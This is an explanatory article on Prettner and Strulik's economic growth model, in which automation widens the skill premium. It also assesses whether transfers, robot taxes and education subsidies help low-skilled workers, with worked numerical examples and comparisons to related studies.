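# Holger Strulik and Klaus Prettner on policy responses to automation-driven inequality

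## How does automation raise inequality in Prettner and Strulik's model?

Holger Strulik and Klaus Prettner, economists who study long-run growth, built a mathematical model of an economy in which research produces machines that replace workers without a college degree and make workers with a degree more productive. They used it to study whether governments can help the people who lose out by paying them transfers, subsidising education, or taxing the purchase or use of machines that replace workers (a robot tax). Their answers were mostly discouraging.

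Strulik has been a professor in Göttingen since 2012 and works on economic growth, population and health, according to the University of Göttingen's page *Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik*. Prettner held a chair at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart when they wrote these papers and moved to the Vienna University of Economics and Business in 2020, according to Prettner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

Prettner and Strulik released four versions of this work. *The Lost Race Against the Machine*, a Hohenheim discussion paper from March 2017, presented the model with a simple scheme of unemployment benefits as the only policy. A revised version with the same title, released in Göttingen later that year, added the finding that redistribution may fail to raise low-skilled incomes. *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality* (2019) added education subsidies, and an article with that title appeared in the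 *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2020. The equations below come from the March 2017 paper, and the account of the policy results is based on the abstracts of the three later versions.

The paper's title alludes to two earlier works. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described a race between education and technology, in which pay gaps widen when schooling fails to keep up with the demand for skill. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's popular book *Race Against the Machine* describes technology that makes firms more productive while removing the need for many kinds of work. Prettner and Strulik wanted to express that book's ideas in the language of growth economics. Earlier growth theory mostly assumed that new machines help workers in general. Even in research on technology that favours skilled workers, unskilled workers still gained, but less than others.

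### Production and pay

Each person in the model lives through three periods of about 25 years. The young decide whether to study. The middle-aged work, spend part of their wage and save the rest, and the old live on their savings. Everyone saves the same fraction of their wage and nobody inherits, so differences in wealth come entirely from differences in pay. Because world markets set the interest rate, the economy can install more machines without driving up the cost of capital.

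Firms produce output Y according to the formula

Y = Lc^(1−α) × (Ls^α + Σx^α)

Here Ls is the number of low-skilled workers, those without a degree. Lc is the number of high-skilled workers, counting only college graduates in production, such as managers and engineers, and not scientists in research. Each x is the quantity of one type of machine, and Σ sums over all the types in use. The number α, between 0 and 1, governs how much low-skilled labour and machines contribute. These two are added inside the bracket because machines do the same kind of job as low-skilled workers. High-skilled labour multiplies everything in the bracket.

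Competition makes firms pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. For low-skilled workers this is the derivative of Y with respect to Ls. The machine term does not depend on Ls, so it drops out:

low-skilled wage = α(Lc/Ls)^(1−α)

There are no machines in this expression. For high-skilled workers in production the derivative keeps the whole bracket:

high-skilled wage = (1−α) × Lc^(−α) × (Ls^α + Σx^α) = (1−α) × Y/Lc

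In an example with invented numbers, α is 0.55, production employs three low-skilled workers for each high-skilled one, and m, the machine term Σx^α divided by Lc^α, is 1. The low-skilled wage is then about 0.34 and the high-skilled wage about 1.27, so the skill premium (the ratio of the high-skilled wage to the low-skilled wage) is about 3.8. If research doubles m to 2, the high-skilled wage rises to 1.72 and the premium to 5.1, while the low-skilled wage stays at 0.34.

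Prettner and Strulik call low-skilled workers "absolute losers" of this kind of progress, which overstates what their equation implies. In the equation, a new machine leaves the low-skilled wage unchanged while output and other people's pay rise. The low-skilled wage falls only if Lc/Ls falls, for instance when graduates leave production to become scientists, and it rises when low-skilled workers become scarcer.

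### Who goes to college

Scarcity can come about because education is endogenous in the model: people choose it, and they respond to the skill premium. People differ in learning ability a, spread evenly between 0 and 1. College takes up a share e = ψ/a − θ of a young person's time. The parameter ψ sets how steeply the effort climbs as ability falls, and θ takes the same amount off everyone's effort. Lost leisure is unpleasant, with a weight B, and a person stays out of college if the unpleasantness outweighs the value of the higher wage later in life:

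−B log(1−e) ≥ β(1+β) log(high-skilled wage / low-skilled wage)

where β is the weight people put on the next period of life. Write w for the relative wage of the low-skilled, which is the inverse of the skill premium. Solving for ability, a person does not study if

a ≤ ψ / (1 + θ − w^k), with k = β(1+β)/B

As machines raise the skill premium, w falls towards zero, the ability threshold for college falls, and more people study. The threshold cannot fall below ψ/(1+θ), the ability at which college would take up all of a young person's time. People below that level lose the race because no wage gap is large enough to get them into college.

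The March 2017 paper contains two errors here. The printed threshold multiplies w by the exponential of k, whereas the study condition makes k an exponent on w. Proposition 7 gives ψ/(1+θ) as the limit of the high-skilled share of the population, but the surrounding text correctly gives it as the limit of the share without a degree. Neither error changes the direction of any result, since both versions of the threshold fall to the same floor as the premium rises.

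The wrong exponent affects the simulations, whose figures fit the printed formula and not the corrected one. With the parameters of the first simulation, a graduate share of 30 per cent goes with a skill premium of about 3 under the printed formula, but about 36 under the corrected one. With the parameters of the second, the economy would have no graduates under the corrected formula. The simulated paths are therefore best read as coming from a slightly different rule for who studies, which Prettner and Strulik did not derive from their own account of how people decide whether to study.

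Suppose the premium of 5.1 in the invented economy above draws enough people into college to leave two low-skilled workers per high-skilled one in production instead of three. The low-skilled wage rises by a fifth, to 0.40, and the premium falls back to 3.9. In the race between education and technology, education is catching up. It can keep doing so only while some people above the ability floor have not yet gone to college.

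### Where the machines come from

Technology is endogenous too. Scientists, all of them high-skilled, invent designs for new types of machine. The number of new designs depends on how many scientists there are, how much they can learn from earlier designs, and how much they duplicate each other's work. A firm buys a design, holds the patent for one generation, and charges more for the machine than it costs to make. With α at 0.55, the markup is about 80 per cent. When the patent runs out, competition brings the price down to cost and firms buy more of the machine. Laboratories and factories compete for the same graduates, so both pay the same wage.

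New machines raise high-skilled pay, higher pay draws more people into college, and some of the extra graduates become scientists who invent more machines. Prettner and Strulik prove that, of two otherwise identical economies, the one with more high-skilled workers employs more of them in research. This loop matters for policy because a tax or transfer that changes who goes to college also changes how fast technology advances.

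Once everyone above the floor has a degree, the economy can settle on a balanced growth path, a long-run state in which output grows while the shares of workers in each group stay constant. Lc/Ls is then constant, and so is the low-skilled wage. The high-skilled wage is a fixed fraction of output per high-skilled worker in production, so it grows as fast as the economy. The skill premium grows at the same rate, so wage inequality rises faster when the economy grows faster. The premium doubles in about 70 years at 1 per cent growth a year, and in about 35 years at 2 per cent.

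The same two wages also affect the labour share and the distribution of wealth. The labour share, the part of national income paid as wages, falls towards 1 − α as the low-skilled part shrinks towards zero. Because everyone saves the same fraction of their pay, high-skilled workers' share of wealth rises towards 100 per cent. Prettner and Strulik note that wealth would be even more unequal in a more realistic model, where poor people save a smaller fraction because they must first cover their needs.

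### Two simulations

When wages and education move together, the equations have no simple solution, so Prettner and Strulik computed the path numerically. Their first calibration (choosing parameter values so that the model matches some real figures) begins in 1900. They set α to 0.55 and chose the other values so that, at the end of the 20th century, about 30 per cent of the population has a degree, productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent a year and research accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy.

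In this run, low-skilled wages end at about 1.4 times their initial level, entirely because low-skilled workers become scarcer. The group's total wage bill falls by 7 per cent, which implies that the group shrinks by about a third. High-skilled wages rise with productivity, and so does the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The minimum ability needed to take a degree, ψ/(1+θ), is high in this run, at 0.52, so about half the population can never take one. When Prettner and Strulik made scientists a quarter more productive and changed nothing else, growth was faster throughout, more people studied, more of them went into research, and inequality rose sooner.

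In the first calibration, productivity growth speeds up in the late 20th century, but actual US growth slowed in that period. A *New York Times* editorial of February 2017, like the economist Jared Bernstein, argued that if automation were accelerating, productivity and investment would be surging, and they were not. So Prettner and Strulik ran a second calibration, fitted to American data from 1950 onwards, in which each generation of scientists finds it harder to build on earlier work. In this version, productivity growth slowly declines to about 1 per cent a year at the end of the 21st century, and the investment rate gradually falls.

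Inequality still rises in the model. The Gini coefficient follows the US data well and approaches a limit of 0.57, close to the share of people who never get a degree (0.56 with these parameters). The two numbers should be close once that group's share of income has fallen to zero and everyone else earns equal wages. The model fits the education data less well, since its share of graduates rises more slowly than the actual share did. Prettner and Strulik suggest that their utility function may be too simple, or that people go to college for reasons other than pay.

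The exercise refutes only part of what the sceptics said, although Prettner and Strulik conclude that it clearly refutes them. In the model, the skill premium grows as long as new machines keep arriving, so weak productivity figures don't prove that automation has stopped widening the pay gap. But the *Times* was writing about acceleration, and in the second calibration the stock of machine designs grows more and more slowly. The good fit to the Gini coefficient also doesn't show how much of the rise in American inequality came from automation, because the model has no other source of inequality and Prettner and Strulik chose the parameters to match the data.

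### The dispute with Piketty

In the March 2017 abstract, Prettner and Strulik contrasted their result on growth with what they called the "famous claim" of Thomas Piketty, the French economist who wrote *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that faster growth reduces inequality. As they read him, it does so by lowering the amount of capital relative to output. In their own model, faster growth means more machines relative to output during the transition, and more inequality.

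In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty (2015) mostly discusses a different mechanism, in which a larger gap between the rate of return on capital, r, and the growth rate, g, magnifies differences in families' wealth. Those differences arise through luck, thrift, inheritance and the number of heirs. In a simple simulation, raising the gap from 2 to 3 per cent increases the richest 1 per cent's share of all wealth from roughly 20–30 per cent to 50–60 per cent. He added that r > g is not a useful tool for explaining rising wage inequality, where the supply and demand of skills matter much more. Prettner and Strulik agree with him on that point.

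Both claims can hold at once. The interest rate is constant in Prettner and Strulik's model, so faster growth does narrow the gap between r and g, but nobody inherits a fortune, so the gap cannot amplify inherited wealth as Piketty describes. The model adds a second channel, through pay, in which inequality rises as growth speeds up. Data are needed to determine which channel is stronger in a real economy, because a model without inheritance cannot compare them. Piketty doubted that robots had mattered much so far, and thought real estate and energy were more important for the recent rise in capital.

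In their revised 2017 abstract, Prettner and Strulik contrasted their result with "conventional wisdom" and no longer named Piketty. The 2019 and 2020 abstracts omit the claim about faster growth. Even in March 2017, they insisted that they were not arguing against growth, since a richer economy has more to share.

### Safe graduates and missing tasks

This all depends on the assumption that machines never do the work of high-skilled workers. Prettner and Strulik acknowledge this, but are not quite consistent about how much it matters. When they set up the model, they write that letting artificial intelligence automate some high-skilled jobs would make it more realistic without changing the main results. In their conclusion, they call the assumption a "more serious simplification" than leaving out the service sector, and propose that later researchers let newer machines replace high-skilled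 workers to a larger degree.

In Prettner and Strulik's model, the skill premium can grow forever only because high-skilled labour multiplies the contribution of every new machine and no machine competes with it. If machines could replace some high-skilled workers as they replace low-skilled workers in the model, those workers' wages would also stop benefiting from new machines. AI has since raised this possibility. The evidence that Prettner and Strulik cite for their division of workers was reasonable for 2017, but it concerned the technology of that period. It included findings that industrial robots reduced the demand for low-skilled labour and that occupations with better-educated workers were less likely to face automation.

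Prettner and Strulik's other strong assumption is that research produces only machines that replace low-skilled labour. In *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2022) let research create new products, and with them new work, as well as automate existing work. As low-skilled wages rise in their model, firms have more reason to automate, so a growing share of innovation goes into replacing workers, the skill premium rises and the labour share falls. When calibrated to the United States, their model reproduces the paths of the skill premium, the labour share and labour productivity. It accounts for much the same trends as Prettner and Strulik's model without assuming that every invention replaces workers.

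In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), research either automates existing tasks or creates new ones for people, and under some conditions the two keep pace. Automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages the creation of new tasks. When workers differ in skill, inequality rises while the economy adjusts but, under certain conditions, then levels off. Prettner and Strulik's model has no such stabilising mechanism once the supply of potential graduates runs out.

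Prettner and Strulik illustrate the difference with a car factory. In their model, researchers invent the robots on the assembly line. In the other models, researchers invent new parts for the car, which people make at first and machines may make later. Prettner and Strulik acknowledge that real research does both, and present their model as a complement to the others, with a "less benign view" of research.

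The effect on low-skilled pay therefore depends crucially on how much new work research creates, which economists can try to measure. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to separate the jobs that automation displaces from those that new tasks bring back. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker effect of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Those decades fit Prettner and Strulik's model better than earlier ones do, although the model sets the effect of new tasks at zero and Acemoglu and Restrepo found only that it had weakened.

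## Do transfers to low-skilled workers help them?

In Prettner and Strulik's model, redistributing tax revenue to low-skilled workers does not reliably make them better off. In the 2019 abstract, they wrote that it is difficult to raise low-skilled incomes as long as both technology and education are endogenous, meaning determined within the model. This is true whether the money comes from a robot tax or from a progressive wage tax, which takes a larger share of high wages. Redistribution unambiguously benefits the poor only when higher education is "stationary", meaning the share of graduates has stopped changing.

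The strength of the claim varies between versions. In the revised paper of 2017, Prettner and Strulik wrote that redistribution "may actually not improve" the disposable income of low-skilled workers. In 2020, they warned more broadly of unintended side effects on inequality, growth and welfare, whichever of the two taxes funds the policy. Neither statement means that transfers always fail. Prettner presented the simulations in July 2019 at WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, whose summary, *Policy Challenges in the Race Against the Machine* (2019), described the picture as "differentiated".

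The March 2017 paper includes no general transfer to low-skilled workers, but its equations show how one could help them less than expected. The mechanisms and worked examples below are reconstructed from those equations, and the simulations in the later versions may work differently in places.

### When a wage tax pays for the transfer

If the government taxes high-skilled wages and pays the proceeds to every low-skilled worker, the gap in take-home pay narrows. Some young people who would only just have found college worthwhile then decide against it, leaving fewer graduates and more low-skilled workers. The low-skilled wage depends on the number of graduates in production per low-skilled worker, so it falls, and part of the transfer only makes up for lower pay.

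The table shows an example in which α is 0.55 and 2 per cent of the workforce is assumed, for illustration, to move from high-skilled production work to low-skilled work. The machine term m is 1, as in the first wage example above.

| | Before the transfer | After two points fewer graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled workers | 70% | 72% |
| High-skilled workers in production | 28% | 26% |
| Scientists | 2% | 2% |
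| Low-skilled wage | 0.364 | 0.348 |
| High-skilled wage before tax | 1.195 | 1.238 |
| Skill premium before tax | 3.28 | 3.56 |

The low-skilled wage falls by 0.016, or about 4.5 per cent. A smaller transfer leaves its recipients worse off. Graduates have become scarcer and earn more before tax, so the skill premium rises. This is one way redistribution could have the side effect of increasing pre-tax wage inequality.

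How much the low-skilled wage falls depends on α. *Fiscal policy and human capital in the race against the machine* (Angelini, Niemann and Röser, 2024) extends the model and sets α at 0.80, in line with Prettner and Strulik's 2020 article. With that value, the same shift lowers the wage by only about 2 per cent.

Changes in education can cancel most of a transfer, but they cannot easily turn it into a loss. In the example, giving every low-skilled worker 0.016 costs each graduate 0.042. But graduates have become scarcer, which has raised each one's pay by 0.043, so both groups are almost exactly back where they started. The gap in take-home pay is as wide as before, so nobody has a new reason to skip college.

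Only a larger transfer reduces the number of people who study. A transfer of 0.020 per low-skilled worker lowers the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled take-home pay from 3.28 to 3.23 and makes low-skilled workers 1 per cent better off. The transfer is worth 5.5 per cent of their original wage, but the fall in that wage cancels more than four fifths of it. The gain is closer to zero when people change their college plans more readily.

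### How slower research can turn a small gain into a loss

Transfers can leave low-skilled workers worse off once technology responds as well. With fewer graduates, laboratories employ fewer scientists, who invent fewer machines. Later generations of graduates then earn less than they otherwise would, which leaves less to tax and gives young people less reason to study.

Suppose that, some generations later, slower research has left m 5 per cent smaller than it would have been without the transfer, and that the workforce is again split 72, 26 and 2. A transfer of 0.014 now leaves low-skilled workers with 0.362 and graduates with 1.179, compared with 0.364 and 1.195 without the policy. The gap in take-home pay is narrower, so fewer people study, but the recipients are 0.7 per cent poorer. This may be why Prettner and Strulik linked the difficulty to technology and education both being endogenous.

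The loss in this example is small, and with the March 2017 parameters it would probably take a long time to appear. Scientists in the model duplicate so much of each other's work that 10 per cent fewer of them produce only about 3 per cent fewer new designs in the first calibration, and about half a per cent fewer in the second. With those parameters, it is much easier to explain why a transfer would achieve little than why it would do serious harm. The later versions may have used parameters that make research more responsive.

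The model also excludes the invention of tools that make low-skilled workers more productive. If scientists could invent such tools, a transfer that enlarged the low-skilled workforce would also enlarge the market for them, which could encourage their invention and help the recipients.

### When a robot tax pays for the transfer

A robot tax makes machines more expensive, so firms buy fewer of them. This makes high-skilled workers less productive, and their wages fall. The tax does not directly change low-skilled wages, so low-skilled workers at first gain only from government transfers funded by the tax.

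Prettner and Strulik derived the demand for machines in March 2017, and a tax can be added to their formula. If the tax raises the price by a fraction t, purchases of each type of machine are multiplied by (1+t)^(−1/(1−α)). A 10 per cent tax therefore reduces purchases by about 19 per cent if α is 0.55 and by about 38 per cent if α is 0.80. The choice of α matters even more here than it did for the low-skilled wage.

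In the example economy, with α at 0.55 and before anyone changes jobs or education plans, a 10 per cent robot tax lowers each graduate's pay by 0.049, or about 4 per cent. It funds a transfer of 0.018 to each low-skilled worker, or about 5 per cent of their wage. A wage tax that raised the same amount would cost each graduate 0.042. The robot tax costs graduates more because it also stops firms from buying machines worth their untaxed price. Under either tax, graduates take home about three times as much as low-skilled workers, down from 3.28 times. The two taxes therefore discourage study about equally, which fits Prettner and Strulik's finding that the source of the money does not change the basic difficulty.

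The robot tax also reduces the number of scientists in research. A company that holds a patent sells fewer machines at the same profit per machine, so a patent is worth about 19 per cent less. Graduates' wages in production fall by only 4 per cent, so laboratories can no longer match them for as many scientists as before. With the first calibration's figure for duplicated research, about a fifth of the scientists move into production.

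That move helps low-skilled workers at first, raising their wage by about 0.6 per cent because more graduates work alongside them. But the smaller research workforce produces about 6 per cent fewer new designs, so graduates' pay, the tax base and the incentive to study all grow more slowly. A government that looked only at the first generation would overestimate how much the tax helps.

Angelini and colleagues include both taxes in their extended model. They show that a robot tax directly lowers only high-skilled wages, whereas a flat wage tax takes the same proportion from everyone, so the robot tax is more redistributive. When they calibrated the model to the United States and raised only the robot tax, both inequality and output were lower in 2045.

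Angelini and colleagues' result sounds more encouraging than Prettner and Strulik's, but the two are compatible. Angelini and colleagues measured inequality mainly by the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers' consumption, which can fall because high-skilled workers consume less, even if low-skilled workers gain nothing. Prettner and Strulik's 2019 abstract is about the income of low-skilled workers.

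### When the share of graduates is fixed

If a transfer cannot change who goes to college, it cannot increase the supply of low-skilled labour. A wage tax takes the same share from scientists and from graduates in production, so neither group has a reason to switch jobs. The low-skilled wage does not change, and low-skilled workers receive the transfer on top of it. Under a robot tax, some scientists move into production, which raises the low-skilled wage a little. Innovation may still slow, and future transfers may be smaller than they could have been, but low-skilled workers always have more than they would without any transfer.

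Economies in the model approach this state in the long run, but with the transfer, the share of graduates settles at a somewhat lower level. A tax that takes a constant share of graduates' pay stops the gap in take-home pay from growing without limit, so some people just above the ability floor never study.

From then on, a constant tax rate yields a transfer that grows as fast as graduates' pay, while the low-skilled wage stays constant. The transfer must eventually exceed the wages low-skilled workers lost when fewer people studied. In this reconstruction, a lasting transfer can therefore leave low-skilled workers worse off only during the transition. But if the transition takes several 25-year periods, it could outlast the working lives of the people the transfer was meant to help.

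Other calculations also suggest that the education response matters. Angelini and colleagues found that the robot tax that maximised welfare was higher when they held the number of graduates on a fixed path than when people could change their plans. But a fixed mix of skills does not by itself justify a robot tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, kept the shares of skilled and unskilled workers constant and still found that the best rate was zero.

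### Benefits and unemployment

The March 2017 paper includes one form of redistribution, benefits for unemployed low-skilled workers. A 2 per cent payroll tax on all wages funds the benefits, and the government spends exactly what it collects. As high-skilled wages rise, tax revenue rises too, so the government can pay benefits that are larger relative to the low-skilled wage.

In this version, low-skilled workers differ in how much they dislike working. Each compares the after-tax wage with the benefit, and those who dislike work most choose the benefit. Prettner and Strulik chose the parameters to match benefits of 52 per cent of the low-skilled wage and an unemployment rate of about 8 per cent in the early 21st century. By the end of the century, benefits reach 60 per cent of the wage, which, according to their formula, raises the share of low-skilled workers without a job from about 13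 to about 33 per cent. Unemployment is even higher if scientists are more productive and the economy grows faster.

People in this model stop working because they prefer the benefit to the job, so their unemployment isn't evidence that the benefits harm recipients. It does mean that a growing part of the population depends on the tax system for its income.

Growth, inequality, the share of graduates and the share of scientists follow almost the same paths as without the benefits. Prettner and Strulik took this to show that low-skilled workers are "redundant" to the rest of the economy. This similarity also helps to explain why the problem with transfers that they reported later did not appear in the extension. A 2 per cent tax on all wages leaves the ratio between high-skilled and low-skilled take-home pay unchanged, so it does not make a degree less worthwhile for people in work. The benefits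 go only to people who stop working, so they reduce the supply of low-skilled labour, whereas a transfer to all low-skilled workers increases it by discouraging study.

From the revised 2017 version onwards, including in 2019, Prettner and Strulik replaced this account with one in which unemployment is involuntary and results from concerns about fair wages. In models of this kind, workers who feel underpaid typically put in less effort. Firms respond by paying more than the wage at which everyone could find a job, and they hire fewer people. If low-skilled workers judge fairness by what graduates earn, each increase in the skill premium raises unemployment further.

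Prettner and Strulik had already hinted at such a mechanism in the March 2017 paper, where they mentioned that a widening pay gap might lead poor people to refuse wages they found degrading. But they chose benefits as the "easiest road" to unemployment in the model. This choice matters for policy. Lower benefits would reduce unemployment in that model by making idleness less attractive, but they would do little for people who want to work at the going wage and cannot find anyone to hire them.

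### Growth leaves more to redistribute

Prettner and Strulik gave the rising benefits as an example of how growth can make it easier to redistribute income from people with rising wages, or people who own robots, to those left behind.

If the government taxes only high-skilled wages, the transfer as a fraction of the low-skilled wage is the tax rate times the skill premium times the number of graduates per low-skilled worker. With 30 graduates for every 70 low-skilled workers and a premium of 4, a 5 per cent tax pays for a transfer of about 9 per cent of the low-skilled wage. If the premium doubles to 8, the same tax pays for about 17 per cent.

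The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made a similar argument in 1906, as Prettner, Geiger and Schwarzer (2018) describe in *Die wirtschaftlichen Folgen der Automatisierung* ("The economic consequences of automation"). He was responding to David Ricardo's fear that machinery could leave workers destitute. Wicksell accepted that a new technology might push wages below what people need to live on, and proposed that the state support workers out of profits. Since the technology raises profits, both workers and owners could still be better off after the payment.

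Wicksell's argument works well for machines that already exist. But in Prettner and Strulik's model, new machines require enough people to become graduates and enough graduates to become scientists, and the tax that compensates today's workers weakens the incentive to do either. Growth still makes compensation affordable, but a government that wants to help low-skilled workers throughout the transition also has to consider how its taxes affect how many people study.

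## Do education subsidies raise education and reduce inequality?

The usual argument for subsidising higher education is that more graduates make skilled workers less scarce and so narrow the skill premium. The economist Jan Tinbergen proposed this in 1975 as a way to win the race between education and technology. Goldin and Katz later called for more financial aid for American students, as Jacobs and Thuemmel (2022) recount in *Optimal linear income taxes and education subsidies under skill-biased technical change*.

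The argument holds in Prettner and Strulik's model, at least at first. In the example economy used for transfers, 70 per cent of workers are low-skilled, 28 per cent are graduates in production and 2 per cent are scientists. If 2 per cent of the workforce moves from low-skilled work to graduate jobs in production, the low-skilled wage rises by 4.5 per cent, from 0.364 to 0.381, and the skill premium falls from 3.28 to 3.04.

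New machines then widen the gap again. The premium returns to 3.28 once the machine term m has grown by about a fifth, which takes about 13 years if the number of machine designs grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Low-skilled workers keep their higher wage. But an economy with more graduates also employs more scientists, so the gap grows faster afterwards than it would without the subsidy.

All this assumes that a subsidy produces more graduates. In their 2019 abstract, Prettner and Strulik wrote that the economic effects of education subsidies depend on how the government funds them, and that the subsidies may reduce education. The March 2017 paper does not include education subsidies, so the explanation below is a reconstruction from its equations.

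### Who pays for the subsidy

Because young people in Prettner and Strulik's 2017 model have no budget of their own, the simplest subsidy to add is a payment that graduates receive in middle age on top of their wage, like student loan cancellation.

If a tax on high-skilled wages funds this payment, graduates pay for their own subsidy. They all earn the same wage, so each gets back what they paid, and nobody has a new reason to study. If graduates could choose their working hours, they would be slightly worse off, because the tax would reduce the reward for an extra hour of work and the subsidy would not offset that reduction. Slightly fewer people would then go to college.

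A robot tax reduces education even when working hours are fixed. Under the 10 per cent tax in the earlier example, each graduate is 0.008 worse off even if graduates receive all the revenue, and their take-home pay falls from 3.28 to 3.26 times that of low-skilled workers.

A subsidy can raise education if people other than graduates help to pay for it. A 1 per cent tax on all wages funds a payment of about 0.020 to each graduate and raises the ratio of graduate to low-skilled take-home pay to 3.34. Low-skilled workers also pay the tax, so they gain only if the subsidy draws more than about 0.45 per cent of the workforce into college, the point at which the rise in their wages offsets the tax.

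Education subsidies cannot help people below the ability floor, because money does not shorten the time college would take them. Once everyone above the floor has a degree, the subsidy only moves money to graduates, and if a tax on all wages funds it, low-skilled workers contribute and get nothing back. To lower the floor, a government would have to make college less demanding for people of a given ability, for instance through better preparation at school. In the model, this means raising θ, and an increase from 0.55 to 0.65 would lower the floor from 0.52 to 0.48.

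### Spending on schools and universities

In Angelini and colleagues' extension of the model, public spending improves the quality of education, which raises human capital, meaning how much a worker gets done in an hour. Everyone benefits from spending on primary and secondary schools, and graduates also benefit from spending on universities. With the parameters they chose, doubling spending per person at both levels raises human capital by about 28 per cent for low-skilled workers and 41 per cent for graduates. Still, only half the population has the ability to obtain a degree.

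Strulik and Prettner calibrate their model to the United States with a 28 per cent flat wage tax, which they call a labour tax, and a 5 per cent robot tax. About 27 per cent of the revenue goes to education and the rest to transfers.

Higher taxes affect inequality through two channels, one of which is redistribution through taxes and transfers. A higher labour tax reduces inequality through this channel if low-skilled workers receive a larger share of the transfers than of wages. A robot tax can do so even if they don't, because it directly lowers only graduates' pay.

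Education spending always widens the gap through the human capital channel. Graduates gain from both levels of education, and better-educated scientists invent more machines, which raise graduates' pay further.

In the US calibration, a higher labour tax raises both output and inequality in 2045 because the human capital channel is stronger than the redistribution channel. A higher robot tax lowers both because the redistribution channel is stronger. Raising the two taxes together by a moderate amount can produce more output and less inequality than current rates do. This result depends on the tax revenue making workers more productive. When Angelini and colleagues held human capital fixed, raising both taxes always reduced output.

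Strulik and Prettner also calculated the tax rates that would maximise welfare if the government gave equal weight to the utility of low-skilled and high-skilled people. The labour tax rises to about 49 per cent in 2045, while the robot tax falls to 0.6 per cent, which encourages research and automation. As the pay gap widens, the robot tax rises to 3.6 per cent by 2120 and the labour tax falls to about 45 per cent.

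This policy makes people richer on average but also more unequal. Output in 2045 is 37 per cent higher than under current tax rates, while the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled consumption is 15 per cent higher in 2045 and 26 per cent higher by 2120. Even with a weight of 0.7 on low-skilled people and 0.3 on high-skilled people, the ratio in 2045 is 9 per cent higher. The calculation covers only the people alive in each period, so it leaves out how today's research affects later generations.

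### Subsidies on top of school spending

Angelini and colleagues then added education subsidies as extra payments to graduates. The table shows the tax increase that is best for welfare in 2045 and its effects, again with equal weights. They measured welfare as an equivalent percentage change in consumption, and inequality again by the consumption ratio.

| Who receives the subsidy | Does spending per person on schools adjust? | Best tax increase | Welfare | Output | Inequality |
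|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | No | No increase in the labour tax helps | – | – | – |
| All graduates | Yes | Labour tax, 11.4 points | +2.4% | −1.5% | −1.2% |
| Only people who would not otherwise study | Yes | Labour tax, 11.9 points | +3.4% | +2.8% | −5.1% |
| Only people who would not otherwise study | Yes | Robot tax, 0.3 points | +0.1% | −0.5% | −0.9% |

The subsidy does harm when spending per person on schools and universities stays the same, because the higher labour tax and the payments lead people to work less, and the money goes to people who are already better off. Welfare rises only when schools receive part of the new revenue. The result is better evidence for spending on schools than for paying people to go to college.

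The fall in inequality also depends heavily on Angelini and colleagues' assumption that low-skilled workers as a group receive a constant share of other transfers. As more people graduate, fewer low-skilled workers divide that share, so each receives more. Angelini and colleagues acknowledge that this is why inequality falls even though the human capital channel pushes it up. If a government cut the transfers as the group shrank, the result would be less favourable.

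Subsidies funded by a robot tax almost always reduce welfare because the tax slows automation, and the one gain in the table is tiny. This agrees with the reconstruction above, in which a robot tax was the worst way to fund a subsidy. The targeted subsidy does best, but a real government would struggle to identify the people who would study only if subsidized.

### Public and private universities

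The main version of Angelini and colleagues' model assumes that the government pays for all university teaching, but in the United States private sources covered about 64 per cent of higher education spending in 2019. When the researchers added private spending to the model, extra public money partly replaced what students would have paid themselves, which weakened its effect through human capital.

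With the American mix of funding, this reverses the main result for the labour tax. A higher rate now lowers both output and inequality. The best policy, again with equal weights, is to start cutting the labour tax immediately and set the robot tax at zero. A positive robot tax eventually becomes worthwhile only if the government gives low-skilled people enough extra weight.

Angelini and colleagues also tested the German mix of private and public education spending, in which private spending is 17 per cent of public spending, compared with 154 per cent in the United States. The results were close to those of the main version, including a positive robot tax. They argue that graduates who have not paid for their education should contribute through a tax on the machines that raise their pay. When graduates have paid for much of their education themselves, the labour tax can redistribute income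 with less loss of output.

The main version is therefore a better guide to countries with mostly public universities than to the United States, although the researchers calibrated it to American data. Raising the two taxes together might still work in Germany, but the calculation does not show this, because it changes little besides university funding.

### Should subsidies rise as technology favours skilled workers?

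Jacobs and Thuemmel tested the advice of Tinbergen, Goldin and Katz in a model where the government taxes everyone's income at the same rate, gives everyone the same payment, and covers a share of the cost of college. They calibrated the model to the United States between 1980 and 2016. In the model, as technology increasingly favours graduates, the best tax rate rises from about 21 to 31 per cent, but the best subsidy falls from about 68 to 49 per cent of the cost of college.

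The technology changes the value of a subsidy in three ways. Drawing more people into college becomes a more powerful way to narrow the pay gap, which is the effect Tinbergen had in mind. But the subsidy goes to people who will earn more than average, and this becomes harder to justify as the gap widens. The subsidy also leads more people to study than is efficient, and the resulting loss grows. When Jacobs and Thuemmel changed the technology and held policy fixed, the benefit from narrower pay gaps grew by about a third, while the loss from excessive study grew by almost nine tenths.

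According to the same article, the government covered 47 per cent of spending on higher education in the United States in 1980 and 35 per cent in 2016. Both shares are well below the best rates in the model, so the fall in the optimum doesn't mean that American subsidies were too high. It would have justified some reduction, but from a much higher starting point.

In a companion paper, *Optimal Taxation of Income and Human Capital and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, Jacobs and Thuemmel (2018) concluded the opposite, that subsidies should probably rise. In that paper, the government can tax graduates and other workers under different schedules, so it can move money directly from one group to the other and does not need to draw extra people into college to narrow the pay gap.

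In the 2022 article, the best available policy encourages too many people to study. New technology makes this more harmful, so the subsidy should fall. In the companion paper, taxes discourage study, so too few people study even under the best policy. New technology makes that shortfall more harmful, so the government should discourage study less. In *Optimal Linear Income Taxation and Education Subsidies under Skill-Biased Technical Change*, an earlier version of the 2022 article, Jacobs and Thuemmel (2020) wrote that the difference between the two results depends entirely on whether taxes can vary with education. They regard a single tax schedule for all education levels as the realistic case, which favours lowering the subsidy.

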